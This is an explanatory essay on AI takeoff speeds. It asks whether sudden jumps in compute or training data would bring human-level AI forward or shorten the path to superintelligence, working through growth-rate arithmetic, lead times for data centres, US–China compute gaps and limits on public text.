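# Would a Sudden Jump in Compute or Data Shorten the Path from Human-Level AI to Superintelligence? The Arguments For and Against Fast Takeoff

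## Two separate questions: when human-level AI arrives, and how long superintelligence takes after that

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work as well as a skilled human, and superintelligence is AI that can do it far better than the best humans. Forecasters ask how long it will be until AGI exists (the timeline) and how long the step from AGI to superintelligence will take (the takeoff interval). A fast takeoff is one with a short interval. Both spans depend partly on how much computing power and data AI developers have. Either supply could change abruptly, for instance if a government launched a crash programme or a war stopped chip shipments. A sudden increase might bring AGI forward, but whether it would also shorten the takeoff interval is a separate question.

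Imagine two worlds that both reach AGI in the middle of 2028. In one of them superintelligence exists by the end of that year. In the other it arrives in 2036. Seen from December 2026, the timeline is the same in both, about a year and a half, while the takeoff interval is six months in one world and eight years in the other. The reverse combination is possible too: AGI might be twenty years away, with superintelligence a month behind it. A simple sum connects the quantities:

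date of superintelligence = date of AGI + takeoff interval

If some event brings AGI forward by a year without changing the time from AGI to superintelligence, superintelligence also comes a year sooner, but takeoff is no faster.

In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published on Planned Obsolescence, AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra assumes that AGI arrives in mid-2028 so that she can compare views about what follows. She suspects that many people who worry little about AI now expect AGI soon but think it will take a very long time to change the physical world. She also warns that the fixed date is a simplification, because someone who expects a slow takeoff will probably expect it to start later too. Whatever slows progress after AGI tends to slow it beforehand.

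The two forecasts can still move in opposite directions. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland moved the model's median date for an "automated coder" (an AI able to replace an AI company's whole coding staff) from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for errors in the model and shortages of data. But he also raised the chance of superintelligence within three years of the automated coder from 43 to 60 percent, because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines but a somewhat slower takeoff, after the model began counting the time developers need to retrain an AI with each new algorithm.

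### How to measure the speed of takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence by how long it would take: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) or fast (minutes to days). He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of his chapter. These categories fit the current argument badly, and a label such as "fast" means little without a number. A forecaster who expects an interval of four months and one who expects eight years disagree about most of what matters for policy, yet both expect a "moderate" takeoff by Bostrom's definition.

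Estimates of takeoff length also use different endpoints. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on regulating the pace of AI, uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that a "takeoff period" would last 1.5 years if labs went at full speed. That period runs from the automated coder to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project defines AGI as this last milestone, so the whole 1.5 years falls before the interval from AGI to superintelligence begins. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, similarly measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Even assuming continuous progress, Davidson gave about a 15 percent chance that this would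 take under a year and about a 60 percent chance that it would take under five.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to define takeoff speed by world economic output instead. He calls takeoff slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. That is growth of a little under 3 percent a year, while doubling in four years requires about 19 percent. A slow takeoff would therefore include a period of growth far above today's rate before growth reached 100 percent a year.

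History mostly follows his pattern. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* compared estimates of world output over thousands of years and found only two apparent exceptions. Between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, though it had never before doubled in 4,000. The other exception, between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, coincides with the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution was not an exception. These findings give the gradual view some support, but the early estimates rest on thin records, and the agricultural exception is a concern if AI might be as large a change as farming was.

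Christiano's "slow" can also be quicker than it sounds. A calculation in the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats AI as a perfect substitute for human workers. If human output is 1 and AI output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was only 1/81 and the total was barely above 1, so the total roughly doubled over those four years (slightly more with ordinary human growth added). By Christiano's test, this takeoff is slow. If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is 1/2, and the total has grown by only about half in the preceding four years, so the takeoff is fast. The border between slow and fast lies near a tripling of AI output each year.

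Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the fast view, objects to the economic measure altogether. In a conversation published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he argued that regulation and bureaucracy can keep useful AI from affecting output figures for years. He gave the example of vaccines, which researchers can already design in a day. Designing them faster would do little to get them to patients. He expected ordinary growth to continue until an AI could bypass such barriers, with catastrophe immediately after. If he is right, AI could advance without producing the four-year doubling in output.

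Cotra measures the speed of takeoff by progress in physical technology. She takes the average pace of the last 20 years or so in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress at that pace the world would make in each calendar year once AI can do all the scientists' intellectual work. On the fast view she describes, AI vastly improves itself within months while physical technology barely advances, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, self-improvement needs automated factories and chip plants as well as better software, so the acceleration is more gradual and people outside the AI companies see it coming.

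The same takeoff can be fast by one of these measures and slow by the other. Suppose AI companies go from AGI to superintelligence in six months, but regulators and the time it takes to build factories hold world output to 20 percent growth a year for the next five years, after which it doubles within a year. Bostrom's measure is the time from AGI to superintelligence, and most people now call six months fast. By Christiano's test the takeoff is slow, because output doubles over four years of 20 percent growth before it first doubles in one. Now suppose that companies run so many copies of the first AGI that world output doubles within a year, without first doubling over four years, and that nobody builds anything much smarter for another thirty years. That takeoff is fast by Christiano's test and slow by Bostrom's measure. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence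 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, attribute the divergence to capability gains inside laboratories before the systems are deployed. Davidson separates "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff" for the same reason. Extra chips or data act on capability first and affect the economy later, through many other channels, so the time from AGI to superintelligence is the better measure for judging the effect of a jump in either.

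Most people who argue for a slow takeoff still expect enormous change within years. Even in Cotra's slow view, the world becomes unrecognisable within years of science being automated. But Cotra thinks many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, only somewhat faster research, or research that needs AI just to keep up its old pace. Sarma and colleagues also describe a view in which superintelligence comes a decade or more after fully automated research, because ideas get harder to find or because hardware and data limit progress.

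### Good's argument of 1965

The idea that the interval might be short goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vernor Vinge kept that condition when he quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century.

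Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good's argument relies on a repetition Good did not spell out, in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. Good gave no reason why the steps should be large or quick, and Ord allows that the gains might fizzle out. Yudkowsky acknowledges that many people have questioned Good's word "unquestionably". Good also started from a machine that already far surpasses every human, which today would be called a superintelligence. To apply to the interval between AGI and superintelligence, the argument has to work from machines that only match human researchers. How fast the loop runs from there is a mathematical and empirical question.

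### Compute, training and effective compute

"Compute" means specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. Developers use it to train AI models, run them and carry out experiments. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers repeatedly, usually for weeks or months on thousands of chips, until the model predicts its training data well or succeeds at set tasks. Running the model means giving it a question or task and computing the response. A single response takes very little compute next to training, but the total rises with every user and every copy at work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on agreements to restrain AI, models a lab at full speed as putting half of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety, and most of the rest into serving customers.

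Developers can get a better model without more chips if they find better algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability they get from a given amount of compute, so a method that reaches the same performance with a third of the compute is three times as efficient. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

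A lab that buys ten times as many chips and makes its algorithms three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. Forecasters often measure effective compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. On that scale the gains are added rather than multiplied, so one order of magnitude from chips and about half of one from algorithms give about one and a half.

Data has no term of its own in this formula. The AI Futures Project assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, and Lifland suspects that modelling data properly would lengthen timelines a bit. Effective compute is a convenient summary of several inputs, but the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* acknowledges a deeper weakness, which is that its value depends on how capability is tested. To call one algorithm three times as efficient as another, a researcher has to compare the compute each needs to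 reach the same capability, and a different test of capability can give a different number.

Before AGI, effective compute mostly determines how capable a model developers can train. After AGI, it also determines how much research labour they have, because they can run many copies of a model that works like a researcher. Ord writes the amount of AI labour as the compute a lab devotes to research multiplied by how efficiently its AI uses that compute. At a given efficiency, doubling the compute doubles the labour, but not necessarily the number of discoveries.

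### Shocks, and what they might change

A shock is a sudden change that takes the available compute or data well off its trend. Training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. That is about a fourfold increase each year, so a developer that only quadruples its training compute in a year has not had a shock.

A one-off shock changes the level, while a lasting shock changes the growth rate. If a developer's compute is on the fourfold-a-year trend and a one-off shock doubles it, the developer has twice the trend amount that year and every year after. If a lasting shock instead raises growth to sixfold a year, the developer has only 1.5 times the trend amount after one year, but 2.25 times after two and about five times after four.

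A state crash programme that pays for one giant data centre raises the level of compute once, while one that keeps adding chip factories and power stations can raise the growth rate for as long as it keeps building. New training data can likewise come as a single archive, or as a method that produces useful data for as long as somebody runs it. A chip blockade leaves existing data centres running but slows their growth, whereas destroying data centres would lower the level immediately.

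The end of a legal cap on training is a less obvious case. Suppose governments limit the size of training runs for three years and then drop the limit. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that installed compute keeps growing whatever a lab does, so a lab that pauses reaches each later level of capability with more compute than it would have had otherwise. When the cap ends, developers can immediately use the chips that have accumulated. This is a one-off shock from an overhang, meaning existing resources that AI could suddenly use once some obstacle disappears.

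Any of these shocks might change when AGI arrives. With more compute or data, developers can train a more capable model sooner. How much time they save depends on how quickly they would have got there on the ordinary trend, and on whether a lack of compute or data was holding them back.

A sudden jump in compute or data shortens the interval between AGI and superintelligence only if the extra resources still make a difference after AGI exists, for example by letting a lab run more AI researchers or more experiments. Suppose that AGI takes a fixed amount of effective compute. A developer with twice the chips reaches AGI sooner and with less efficient algorithms, but has the same effective compute when it gets there as it would have had at the later date. Whether superintelligence then follows more quickly depends on whether chips or algorithms matter more for the next stage. The interval could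 even grow if, for example, a new source of data brought AGI forward to a year when the world had far fewer chips to run it on.

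## How far a jump in compute would bring human-level AI forward

Suppose developers will reach AGI once they have a certain amount of effective compute. A sudden increase then saves them the time they would otherwise have needed to grow by the same factor. With both quantities in orders of magnitude, the saving is a simple division:

years saved = size of the shock ÷ yearly growth of effective compute

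If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a sudden hundredfold increase would bring human-level AI forward by two years. The faster effective compute is already growing, the less time a sudden increase saves.

The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (last updated November 2026). Better algorithms and data also make models three times cheaper to develop each year, according to a common estimate given in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Together, these trends increase effective compute fifteenfold a year, or by 1.18 orders of magnitude. At that rate, a hundredfold jump saves about 1.7 years.

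A jump in compute would have to be about 21 orders of magnitude to replace 18 years of growth and cut the wait for human-level AI from 20 years to 2. The training compute of leading models has grown by only about four orders of magnitude since 2020.

The threefold figure for software is the least certain number in this calculation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 survey of the estimates, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly developers cut the compute needed to match a level of capability already reached. It finds a rate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, depending on the method of averaging, and forecasts about 20-fold for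 the following year. Lifland's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* settles on 6.3-fold.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, is far more sceptical. Leaving aside the Transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models), he thinks improvements to the learning algorithm have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He counts better data separately, so his figure for all software progress would be higher. The table applies the formula to each of these rates, assuming fivefold growth in training compute each time.

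| Software progress per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Years saved by a hundredfold shock | Orders of magnitude needed to cut 20 years to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 6.5× | 2.5 | 15 |
| 3× | 15× | 1.7 | 21 |
| 6.3× | 32× | 1.3 | 27 |
| 10× | 50× | 1.2 | 31 |
| 20× | 100× | 1.0 | 36 |
| 60× | 300× | 0.8 | 45 |

People who believe in very fast software progress usually expect AGI soon, but on this arithmetic a sudden supply of chips should matter less to them. Even on the sceptical figure for software progress, a hundredfold jump in compute would bring AGI forward by only two and a half years.

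A lasting increase in the growth rate of compute shortens the wait for human-level AI by a proportion rather than a fixed number of years. If training compute grew tenfold a year instead of fivefold, and software progress stayed at threefold, effective compute would grow by 1.48 orders of magnitude a year instead of 1.18. Any wait would shrink by about a fifth, so ten years would become eight.

### When a shock could turn decades into years

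Under the forecasts of a few years ago, the same jump in compute would have brought human-level AI forward by much more. In her 2020 report Bio Anchors, Cotra used comparisons with biology, such as the computation a brain performs, to estimate how much compute it would take to train human-level AI. She then projected when a developer could afford that much. Her median date was around 2050.

Bio Anchors assumed roughly that, after 2025, chip performance per dollar and algorithmic efficiency would each double every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training run would double every two years. At those rates, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.39 orders of magnitude. A hundredfold jump then brings human-level AI forward by five years, and cutting the wait from 20 years to 2 takes a jump of seven orders of magnitude instead of 21. If spending also stops growing,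 effective compute grows only about 1.7-fold a year. A hundredfold jump then brings human-level AI forward by more than eight years, and a jump of about 20,000-fold would cut the wait from 20 years to 2.

Growth turned out to be faster than Cotra had assumed. Epoch AI cites a criticism by the writer Scott Alexander that her 2050 date may have been more than a decade too late because she underestimated software progress, and it puts her more recent estimate in the 2030s. Faster growth moved the forecast earlier without a sudden jump in compute, and it also reduced how much further such a jump could move it.

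Someone who expects AGI in 20 years and expects effective compute to grow fifteenfold every year until then must believe that AGI needs over 23 orders of magnitude more effective compute than we have today. A long timeline makes more sense if growth is about to slow down, and in that case a shock brings AGI forward by more than it would at today's growth rate. For example, if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year for three more years and then doubles each year until AGI arrives in year 20, a hundredfold shock today brings AGI forward by 6.6 years, because it removes slow years at the end. The formula should therefore use the growth rate expected just before AGI.

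Another reason to expect a long wait is that AGI may need an idea nobody has had yet. In that case, more compute would bring AGI closer only by helping someone find the idea, and the formula would not apply.

### Whether better algorithms come with time or with compute

The formula assumes that software improves at its own pace while compute jumps. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give reasons to doubt this. They started from an estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible. They removed modern features from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested,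 including the move to the Transformer, made training 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Even with generous allowances for inventions they had not tested, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency at small scale.

They then trained models of different sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), to compare the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that it displaced after 2017. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level.

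Gundlach and colleagues extend these curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 and estimate a 352-fold gain from the Transformer. A better way of dividing compute between model size and training data multiplied that gain by 3.7, and all the other changes multiplied it by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the total in orders of magnitude. A developer who adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only trained bigger models, without inventing anything, would have seemed to make rapid algorithmic progress every year when measured against the LSTM.

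If this is right, a jump in compute also brings much of the software progress. In the extreme case, where all software progress comes from scale, a hundredfold jump saves the time compute would have taken to grow a hundredfold. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is 2.9 years instead of 1.7. Cutting 20 years to 2 would still take a jump of between 12 and 13 orders of magnitude.

The evidence for the extreme case is thin. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to about five orders of magnitude more compute than the largest LSTM runs used, an extrapolation Epoch AI calls heroic. The Gundlach study also included no experiments on data and covered only methods known by 2023. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. The saving from a hundredfold shock probably lies between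 the two figures.

Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate of software progress depends on the baseline algorithm. For the same series of modern models, efficiency grows 63 percent a year compared with the LSTM but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. Nobody trains large LSTMs any more, so a high rate measured against them is a poor guide to future progress.

### Whether developers could use the extra compute at once

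A lab that suddenly gets a hundred times its usual compute lacks the experience it would have gained by scaling up at the usual rate. It may have to learn at each scale before it can use the next one well.

The better way of dividing compute, which Gundlach and colleagues credit with a 3.7-fold gain, is a good example. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule for splitting a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. The rule gave too little to data, partly because they had derived it from small models. Researchers at DeepMind corrected it in 2022. Byrnes suggests that the error went uncorrected until then because it made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding it required a series of expensive runs. A lab that had received a hundredfold increase in compute in 2020 would probably have used the first of it to train models that were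 too large for their training data. But it would also have had enough compute to run the experiments that exposed the mistake, and might have found it before 2022.

Larger clusters are also harder to use efficiently. Byrnes describes a hypothetical company that uses 60 percent of its chips' theoretical capacity, buys more chips, and drops to 40 percent because of problems with the connections between them. Its engineers then need time to get back to 60 percent.

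Josephson and Davidson disagree about how much large-scale experience matters. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, divides algorithmic advances into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. Three advances of the first kind together gave a 3.5-fold gain on a small version of GPT-2, while he estimates that the Transformer gives a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. He concludes that developers need large amounts of compute to find and check the most valuable ideas. Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few labs can afford runs at the largest scale. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, which was a lot a few years ago. His classification relies heavily on published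 papers, and his experiments cover only a single small scale, so it cannot settle the disagreement.

The closest real case is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. A project of that size normally takes one to two years. xAI soon had models near the front of the field, but they seem to have needed a lot of compute for what they could do. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, by Epoch AI's figures. If experience explains the whole difference, xAI lost 0.7 orders of magnitude, or about seven months of progress at the fifteenfold rate. A single comparison proves little, and Epoch AI doubts that the gap reflects better software. But it suggests that a lab can quickly put a sudden supply of chips to use, with some loss of efficiency.

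After a tenfold or hundredfold jump in compute, then, the benefit seems more likely to be delayed by some months than lost entirely. Nobody has any experience to judge whether today's training methods would work at all after a jump of ten or twenty orders of magnitude.

### How large a real shock could be

The quickest way for a lab to get more compute is to take over chips that others already use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent, and the five labs with the most compute probably had less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers, and uses such as social media recommendation systems.

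If OpenAI had obtained every AI chip in the world, it would have had seven to ten times as much compute. At the rate of fifteenfold a year, that equals eight to ten months of growth. Training uses only a small part of a lab's compute, so with all those chips a single training run might have reached a hundred times the normal size, but only if OpenAI had stopped its experiments and cut off its customers. A hundredfold jump in training compute is therefore near the limit of what anyone could do with existing chips.

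That reserve is shrinking. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. World capacity roughly tripled in 2025. If two labs with a fifth of the world's compute quadruple their share of it every year while the total triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years. After that, they can grow no faster than the industry.

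Larger additions to computing capacity take longer to build. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2025) compiled data on how long projects take from planning to use.

| What the developer has to do | Spending on compute | Typical lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
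| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. When they wrote, OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion and was growing about 2.2-fold a year, which pointed to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would push that back to about 2035. Money is another obstacle, because investors do not know what a system a thousand times larger would earn. Edelman and Ho expect them to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase and wait for the results before deciding on the next one. Chip factories are one bottleneck, but according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the scarce parts in 2025 were high-speed memory and the advanced packaging that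 joins memory to processor.

Lead times reduce the value of a crash programme even if it succeeds, because ordinary growth continues during construction. Suppose a government orders a data centre that can train a model with a hundred times the compute of today's largest run. Gigawatt data centres take about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI's figures. If the trend holds, the largest run grows 29-fold in that time. When the data centre opens, it can train a model with only 3.4 times the compute of the largest run at that point, and the project has brought AGI forward by about five months.

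The boom in demand after ChatGPT's release is one example of such a jump. In 2023, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year, compared with 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Treated as a one-year shock, the faster growth amounts to a 2.4-fold jump, which would bring human-level AI forward by four months.

Edelman and Ho concede that enough political will could shorten these delays. For example, developers could apply for permits before they have the money, and robots might one day speed up construction. But a government that wants a very large jump in compute will have trouble making it happen suddenly, and a gradual increase is hard to distinguish from the existing trend.

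### Losing compute

A one-off loss of compute would delay AGI, just as a one-off gain would bring it forward. If a war destroyed nine tenths of the compute available to developers and growth then continued as before, AGI would come ten months later at the fifteenfold rate, or up to 17 months later if software progress depends entirely on compute. Slower growth is more serious than a one-off loss because the delay keeps increasing.

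Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much slower growth would cost. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation group METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Their model has two equations:

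Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is the compute that labs use for experiments. In the first equation, the time horizon depends on effective compute. In the second, the speed of algorithmic progress depends on experiments, where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, compute growth eventually determines how fast everything on the right-hand side of the first equation grows. Whitfill and colleagues also argue that F is a power law, because both compute and time horizon have grown at steady exponential rates. It follows that halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

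The simple formula predicts a smaller slowdown. If training compute grew by 0.35 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.7 and software still improved threefold a year, progress would slow by only 30 percent. If compute stopped growing, progress would continue at about 40 percent of its old speed through software alone, whereas in Whitfill and colleagues' model it would gradually fade. That model also implies that a hundredfold jump in all research compute would save 2.9 years, as in the extreme case above, once algorithms had caught up.

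The researchers tested the power law on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each trained in several sizes with the same methods. Time horizon rose with training compute along similar lines in both. They estimate that ten times the compute with unchanged algorithms makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The lines bend slightly downward at the top, which might mean diminishing returns, and they do not consider two families decisive.

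The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending, in which growth stays close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. On the old trend, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2029, but with the slowdown it would do so in 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to come after growth slows. Allowing for diminishing returns lengthens the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

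These delays depend on the assumption that experimental compute, not researchers, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues also tested a case where human researchers matter too. Halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent, instead of 50. But they deliberately exclude the possibility that AIs doing research could speed up progress without more chips. If that happens, the forecast no longer applies.

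Spending by OpenAI and Anthropic shows no slowdown yet, but one could come even without a war or blockade if the leading labs run out of chips to rent from others. Total spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, close to 1 percent of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the labs have used up these chips, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if total spending more than doubled every year.

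### Chinese developers as a test

Chinese developers have had much less compute than American ones, partly because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The formula predicts that a developer with a tenth of the compute and equally good software would be ten months behind at the fifteenfold rate, or 17 months behind if software progress depends entirely on compute.

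The actual lag has been somewhat shorter. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, the model looked only about two months behind. CAISI's figure deserves more trust because its tests included unpublished tasks, which developers cannot train for. However, CAISI has a national interest in the result.

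Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 prompted similar arguments in July 2026. Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, after it beat the best American models in a web design test. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the leading models at hacking tasks.

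Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is one reason the lag is shorter than the compute gap predicts. It lets a developer with few chips benefit from the compute a rival has used. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes training several times more efficient across a broad range of abilities. If the factor is three, the predicted lag falls from ten months to about five, or from 17 months to nine. The observed lag of seven or eight months is between those two reduced predictions, so the Chinese case is compatible with both versions of the formula.

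Other factors also make the comparison harder to interpret. Chinese developers can copy published ideas, hire people from American labs, smuggle chips or rent them abroad. Anthropic, which competes with these companies and favours strict export controls, says they have kept up only through distillation and loopholes in the controls. Chinese developers have also found ways to train models with less compute. Josephson notes that DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 31 million on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

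The compute gap between the United States and China may now widen. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A change in American policy could abruptly reverse this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. That would be a very large increase in compute for Chinese labs, but it would bring the world's first AGI forward only if they then overtook the leading labs or pushed them to move faster.

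Developers can only distill or copy from someone further ahead. If a chip shortage held back every developer at once, none would have a stronger model to learn from, and each tenfold loss of compute would probably delay progress by more than the Chinese lag suggests.

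## What a jump in training data could and could not do

A developer who suddenly has far more chips also needs data to train on. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a piece of text averaging about 0.8 of an English word) across an enormous collection of writing. This takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a developer with more compute can train a bigger model, use more text, or both.

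Researchers call DeepMind's 2022 correction of the older OpenAI rule the Chinchilla rule. It tells developers to increase both in proportion, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, turn this into a formula for the best amount of text:

tokens = √(20/6 × training compute)

OpenAI's GPT-4 took an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations to train. For that much compute, the formula gives about 13 trillion tokens. With a hundred times the compute, it gives a model ten times as large trained on ten times as much text, or about 130 trillion tokens. With a thousand times the compute, it gives about 400 trillion tokens.

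If the developer cannot find the extra text, part of the new compute goes to waste. DeepMind's researchers described the prediction error of a language model with the equation

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. A bigger model shrinks only the middle term. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper, works out what happens if D cannot rise above 300 trillion tokens. Enlarging the model then achieves at most what a hundredfold increase in compute would achieve with enough text. So once the text has run out, even a ten-thousandfold jump in pretraining compute would save no more than about 1.7 years at the fifteenfold rate.

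Extra text of the usual quality is just as little help to a developer who is short of chips. With the same compute, training on ten times as much text requires a model a tenth of the size, which performs worse than one that balances size against the amount of text.

### How much public text is left

In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. In 2024 they moved the date to 2028, with an 80 percent chance that it falls between 2026 and 2032. They estimate that the roughly 250 billion web pages in Google's index contain 510 trillion tokens, though the true figure could be between 130 trillion and 2,100 trillion. After removing duplicates, developers can use 10 to 40 percent of web text without much loss. They can also train on the same text several times, which the researchers treat as equivalent to having up to five times as much data.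 That leaves an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens. The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years.

The date moved by four years because carefully filtered web text turned out to be at least as useful as books and scientific papers, and because models could be trained repeatedly on the same text with little loss. Similar surprises could move the date again.

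The date also depends on how companies train. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often "overtrain" them, using many more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends. At a hundred times the recommended ratio, the same compute uses ten times as much text, and Epoch AI calculates that the stock would have run out in 2025. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment on podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports that leading models are overtrained by a factor of up to a hundred. The best-supplied labs may therefore have used most of the useful public web already. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, agrees that a shortage of good text held back progress in 2025, though new training techniques made up for it.

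Paying people to write more is possible but very expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Synthetic data and tasks that a computer can check

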